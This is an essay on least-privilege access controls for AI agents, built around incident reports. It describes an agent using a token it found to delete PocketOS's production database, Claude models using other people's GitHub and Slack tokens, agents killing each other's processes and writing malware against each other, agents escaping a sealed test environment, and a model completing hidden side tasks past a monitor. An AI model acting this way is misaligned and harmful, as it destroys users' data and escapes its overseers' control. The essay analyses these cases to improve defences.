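|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance (ASD's ACSC) | Yes, as part of any organization's use of agents | Yes, with unique keys or certificates | Yes, for each task | Only if the company arranges an outside review |
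| NIST's posts on agent identity (NIST; Biometric Update) | Yes, as part of business use generally | Yes, linked to whoever operates the agent | Yes, and only temporarily | There is no finished standard to check against |
| Practices for training and evaluation (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Yes in training and evaluation; possibly in everyday work | Not in the published summaries | Yes, for intended tasks | Only if the company hires auditors or reports incidents |

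The six-agency guidance suggests regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges, and the October practices suggest independent auditors who assess a developer's controls and monitoring. Neither gives auditors a right of access, and the company chooses what to publish afterward. The October practices also ask developers to share incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and NSA and, where appropriate, with the public as early as feasible, which leaves developers a lot of discretion over timing. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a system there.

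Staff of the law firm Epstein Becker Green predict in the National Law Review that the October practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for deciding whether a company acted reasonably. They also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If that happens, a developer whose agent damages another company's systems might have to show a court what access the agent had and why. The practices call for tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, which would help a claimant.

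The same article advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could mean that outsiders learn the least about the most important incidents.

A simple audit of access before anything goes wrong would be more useful. An auditor could pick 100 running agents at random and look each one up in the company's registry. For each agent, she could list the permissions its credentials carry, compare them with those of the employee who started it, and check which ones the task required. She could also test whether any service accepts a key that isn't in the registry. The company could publish the totals without naming any internal systems.

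## What does limiting access prevent, and what can still go wrong?

Such an audit would compare the permissions a company gave each agent with those its task required. But in several well-documented incidents, the agent used a credential nobody had given it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. Its production database was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which the company uses for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

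When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with the backups stored on the same volume.

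The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent's job was in staging, but it could reach any service whose key it could find on the machine. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by action, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. The table applies Railway's four kinds of access to the case.

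| Kind of access | What it opens | Would it have protected the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the customer's account | No; the agent found one of these |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Only if production was in another workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Yes, if limited to staging |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants to an outside application | Yes, if the user hadn't granted deletion |

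A project token limited to staging would have saved the database. But PocketOS wanted to manage web addresses, probably those of its live service, and a token for that has to work in production. As Abdelwahab describes them, the three kinds of token limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there, so a production token could presumably still have deleted the volume. Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be narrowed at all, but he was apparently right that he couldn't get one that only managed web addresses.

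Even with the same token, a sandbox could have kept the agent from reading the unrelated file, and a credential broker could have kept the token off the machine. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone.

Railway made deletion reversible. Its website already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. A delay works even if the company has misjudged what access the agent needs, and it gives people time to notice a mistake that took nine seconds. It would not help with stolen data, because nobody can take back a copy.

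The agent had also been instructed in writing not to guess, and not to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked. Afterward it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions didn't prevent the deletion. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

### Other people's keys

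Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, its staff saw the model look for credentials. Anthropic gathered hundreds of observations from employees who used early versions, and it described two cases in the model's system card, which reports how the model behaved in testing.

In one case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It could have asked the employee to log in. Instead, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it.

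In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to ask a Slack bot that answers from the knowledge base, posting the question in a public channel from its user's account.

Giving the agent's own account fewer permissions would not have prevented the GitHub case, because the account had no GitHub access to remove. The agent used a misplaced token instead. Anthropic could have prevented this by finding and revoking the token, or by tying it to a cryptographic key that only its owner held. GitHub's log would presumably have shown the token owner's name, although the owner had nothing to do with the task.

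Narrower access would have helped more in the Slack case. Anthropic had intentionally given the computer broad permissions, and the agent could post as the user only because her token was on it. With its own Slack account, the agent would have posted under its own name, and the bot's owners could have decided whether the bot should answer agents.

Granting the missing search tool might have been even better, since Anthropic had no general objection to models reading such material. For an assessment of Opus 4.6, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 access to internal tools that contained most of its evaluation results and most reports on model behavior.

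Anthropic also had a model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal Claude Code use. The check found occasional incidents of the same kind, including some where the agent switched to overly broad permissions after narrower ones failed. Anthropic didn't publish a count, so the rate is unknown.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* attributes the pattern to "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks" and finds no sign of a hidden aim. The two token cases fit that explanation, since the model used each credential to do the job the employee had requested. But the explanation also means a company can't rely on good intentions to keep an agent within its permissions, because the model used the GitHub token despite recognizing that it was someone else's.

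### Agents that share a computer

In another case from the system card, when a process it had started seemed broken, Opus 4.6 stopped every process on the system that belonged to its user, not just that one. If the agent had had its own account on the machine, the same action would have stopped only its own processes.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes agents that stopped each other's processes while working in a shared directory. The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, a later model related to Mythos Preview. On most operating systems, a program without administrator rights can stop only processes that belong to its own user account, so the agents probably shared an account or had rights over each other's accounts.

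If each agent had had its own account without administrator rights, the operating system would have refused the commands, whether the agent was tidying up, fixing what looked like a fault or trying to remove a rival. The log would also have recorded which agent gave each command. Protecting the files as well would require giving each agent a working copy that the others could not change.

Separate accounts give little protection if the agents can administer the machine. In an experiment Anthropic published in August, three agents had to rewrite the same project in three different programming languages without knowing about each other. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that within four hours the agents had written self-replicating malware to use against each other. They stopped each other's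 processes and disabled user accounts, which normally takes administrator rights.

Separate identities also couldn't have made the three assignments compatible. If all three agents have permission to edit one project, the access rules don't determine which language it should end up in. Someone has to notice the conflict before the work starts, or give each agent its own copy.

According to ThaiCERT, newer models such as Mythos resolved 98% of these conflicts themselves. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 2% would still matter in a company with tens of thousands of agents. If those agents ran into a hypothetical 1,000 conflicts a day, about 20 would go unresolved. Fixed limits on an agent's ability to stop other agents' work would keep those 20 from doing much damage.

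In a different experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents separate virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each finding. This setup let the agents share what they learned without sharing a machine, but it doesn't limit what one agent can persuade another to do.

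### How narrow permissions combine

Anthropic's incident-response agent had passed a security review before it got another agent to write a code fix in November 2025. Clinton says the review covers what untrusted material an agent reads, what actions it can take and for whom, how much damage it could do, and how well the company can observe it.

The agent read only Anthropic's own logs and Slack messages, so an attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account to reach it. It could post in Slack and create documents, but it could not change anything else. Every action was recorded in the system where the security team looks for incidents.

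During the incident, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had finished its assignment, that no person was there, and that it might fix the problem. It then messaged the coding agent.

Strictly speaking, the answer about actions was still correct, because the agent had only posted a message. But the coding agent read Slack and could write code, so permission to post a message amounted to permission to request a code change. An agent's practical reach is therefore wider than its list of permissions:

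reach = the agent's own permissions ∪ whatever others will do at its request

The overlap rule can only reduce access, but this formula combines the two sets of permissions. Suppose 20 agents share a chat channel and each has five permissions that none of the others has. A reviewer who examines the agents one at a time will see only five permissions for each. But if every agent acts on the others' requests, each can in effect use all 100.

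Information can spread the same way. The incident agent could read production logs, and the coding agent could add text to the codebase, where different people would read it. Copying a log line into a proposed code change would have been a minor leak, because these logs hold no personal data. If the logs had contained customer records, the two agents could have caused a serious leak without either exceeding its permissions.

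Clinton concludes that the controls worked. The request was in a Slack channel that people could read, and a person reviewed the only action that changed anything important. Agents at Anthropic now routinely communicate in chat channels while people watch. The argument is sound for these two agents because the coding agent's output always goes to a reviewer. It would fail for an agent that can restart services without approval, since the service would already be down by the time someone read the message.

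To prevent this, companies could apply the overlap rule and accept that some fixes will wait for an engineer. They could also limit the incident agent to posting in channels that no other agent reads. The least disruptive option is to repeat the security review for the two agents as a pair, treating anything one agent can ask the other to do as something it can do itself.

A fixed set of tools limits each action an agent can take, but not what it can achieve by combining those tools with other agents or services. Anthropic's incident agent had three fixed tools and still did something nobody had planned. Abdelwahab therefore claims too much when he writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's connection for AI tools because it offers a fixed set of tools.

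### When the model changes

The incident agent asked another agent for a fix only after it was upgraded to Claude Opus 4.5, though its permissions hadn't changed. Those permissions had seemed restrictive enough partly because the older model either didn't try to get around them or couldn't. Nobody had listed the older model's limitations as a safeguard, so nobody checked whether they still applied after the upgrade.

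Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show a similar change in how well instructions work. The testers gave models on-screen computer tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and recorded how often each model used an unapproved workaround. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 did this even in versions of the test that told it not to. In one example, it frequently worked around a broken web page despite instructions to use only that page.

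Although Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5 in some respects, it was slightly less likely to take the most blatant shortcuts in these tests and more careful with destructive commands in coding tests. An upgrade can therefore make some restrictions unnecessary and others inadequate, and a company can't predict which ones from an overall safety score.

Clinton recommends designing controls for the model a company expects to have in six months. He warns against relying on detailed prompts and surrounding software, because companies tend to remove them as models improve, and doing so also removes any security controls they provided.

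The six-agency guidance advises testing an agent again when its model changes, which would also help. A company could repeat the agent's gradual rollout after each upgrade, starting in a test copy of the environment, where the agent's actions have no real effect. This would delay every upgrade.

### Limits that fail

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment that was meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face's systems, sharing discoveries on a message board as they went. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents used methods others had posted. Access rules therefore have to work even after containment fails, and against agents that can use everything the group has learned.

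Some supposed limits were never in place. In the evaluations in which Claude models broke into outside systems, the prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the connection was open. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the prompt also set no boundaries on access, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The false statement made that mistake more likely, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to think whatever it reaches is fake.

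Blocking the connection would have prevented these breaches, and someone could have found the gap by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. According to the blogger thezvi, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real sites in three of those cases. Because almost every run with the faulty limit ended without a breach, a record of runs without breaches is weak evidence that a limit works.

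Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Thezvi is skeptical of Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior, because nobody noticed an open connection until OpenAI's incident prompted a review.

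### What narrow access costs

Strict access limits can stop an agent from finishing its work. In Muruaga's tests, they made about one in six otherwise successful tasks fail. A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish, as happened in the Opus 4.6 cases. The agent without a search tool posted in public under its user's name, which was arguably worse than letting it search.

Defenders of least privilege can reply that companies should remove stray credentials rather than widen everyone's access. If the Slack token hadn't been on the machine, the agent would have had to ask for help or stop. That's true, but a company with thousands of old keys can't remove them all at once. Until it has, any agent that is refused access should have an easy way to request it and a clear instruction to do so. Anthropic found that prompting reduced some of Opus 4.6's excess initiative in coding, but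 not when the model was operating a computer through its screen.

Employees get around limits too. Clinton thinks most unauthorized use of agents starts because the approved route is slow. In the milder PocketOS case, a customer who only wanted to manage web addresses ended up with a token that allowed everything because it was the easiest one to create. Strict rules that people avoid can therefore lead to broader access than moderate rules would.

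Clinton's answer is for reviewers to quickly approve agents that read nothing an attacker could have written, because he considers the risk specific to agents close to zero in those cases. An employee who can build an agent on a platform the company can see, as Anthropic's compliance staff do, has little reason to connect one secretly. Clinton's condition makes sense for prompt injection, but it is too generous as a general rule, because the incident agent met it and still surprised its owners.

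Railway now offers its customers a route like this. An agent can connect through the user's browser login, the user chooses which projects it may reach, and the token expires quickly and is never stored in a file. This is also less work than creating a permanent token, so users have a reason to choose it even if they don't care about security.

Least privilege works less well when an agent's assigned job is to write important code, because a flaw in that code is enough to do harm. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic considers two extremes. If models couldn't reliably do complex work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely. If models routinely did major technical work with as little oversight as senior engineers get, it would consider such harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely the company monitored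 them.

Anthropic hadn't reached the second extreme by July, since people still reviewed each change from its internal coding agent, but it was relying more on that review. The *Sabotage Risk Report* gives some idea of how hard a reviewer's job can be. In a test called SHADE-Arena, testers told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time with a monitor watching its reasoning.

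Anthropic finds this reassuring, because a model with such a success rate and a real hidden goal would very probably get caught. That argument works best for a plan that needs many successes in a row, but an attacker may need only one security flaw. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, a model that made five attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%, unless someone caught an earlier attempt and stopped it. However, the testers had instructed the model to deceive, and Anthropic found no evidence that it would try this on its own.

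Honest mistakes are a more immediate concern. Thezvi objects that the main misalignment scenario in Anthropic's August report excludes sloppy code and errors made in good faith. None of the agents at PocketOS or in Anthropic's token cases appears to have intended harm. A reviewer who looks only for signs of bad intent could miss a serious flaw introduced by an agent trying to finish its task.

Least privilege can still limit the damage from bad code written by an agent, but the limit has to apply to the account the code runs under. If a billing program's service account can read only billing records, a flaw in the program exposes only those records. If that account has administrator rights, the agent's own narrow permissions won't stop the flaw from exposing other data.
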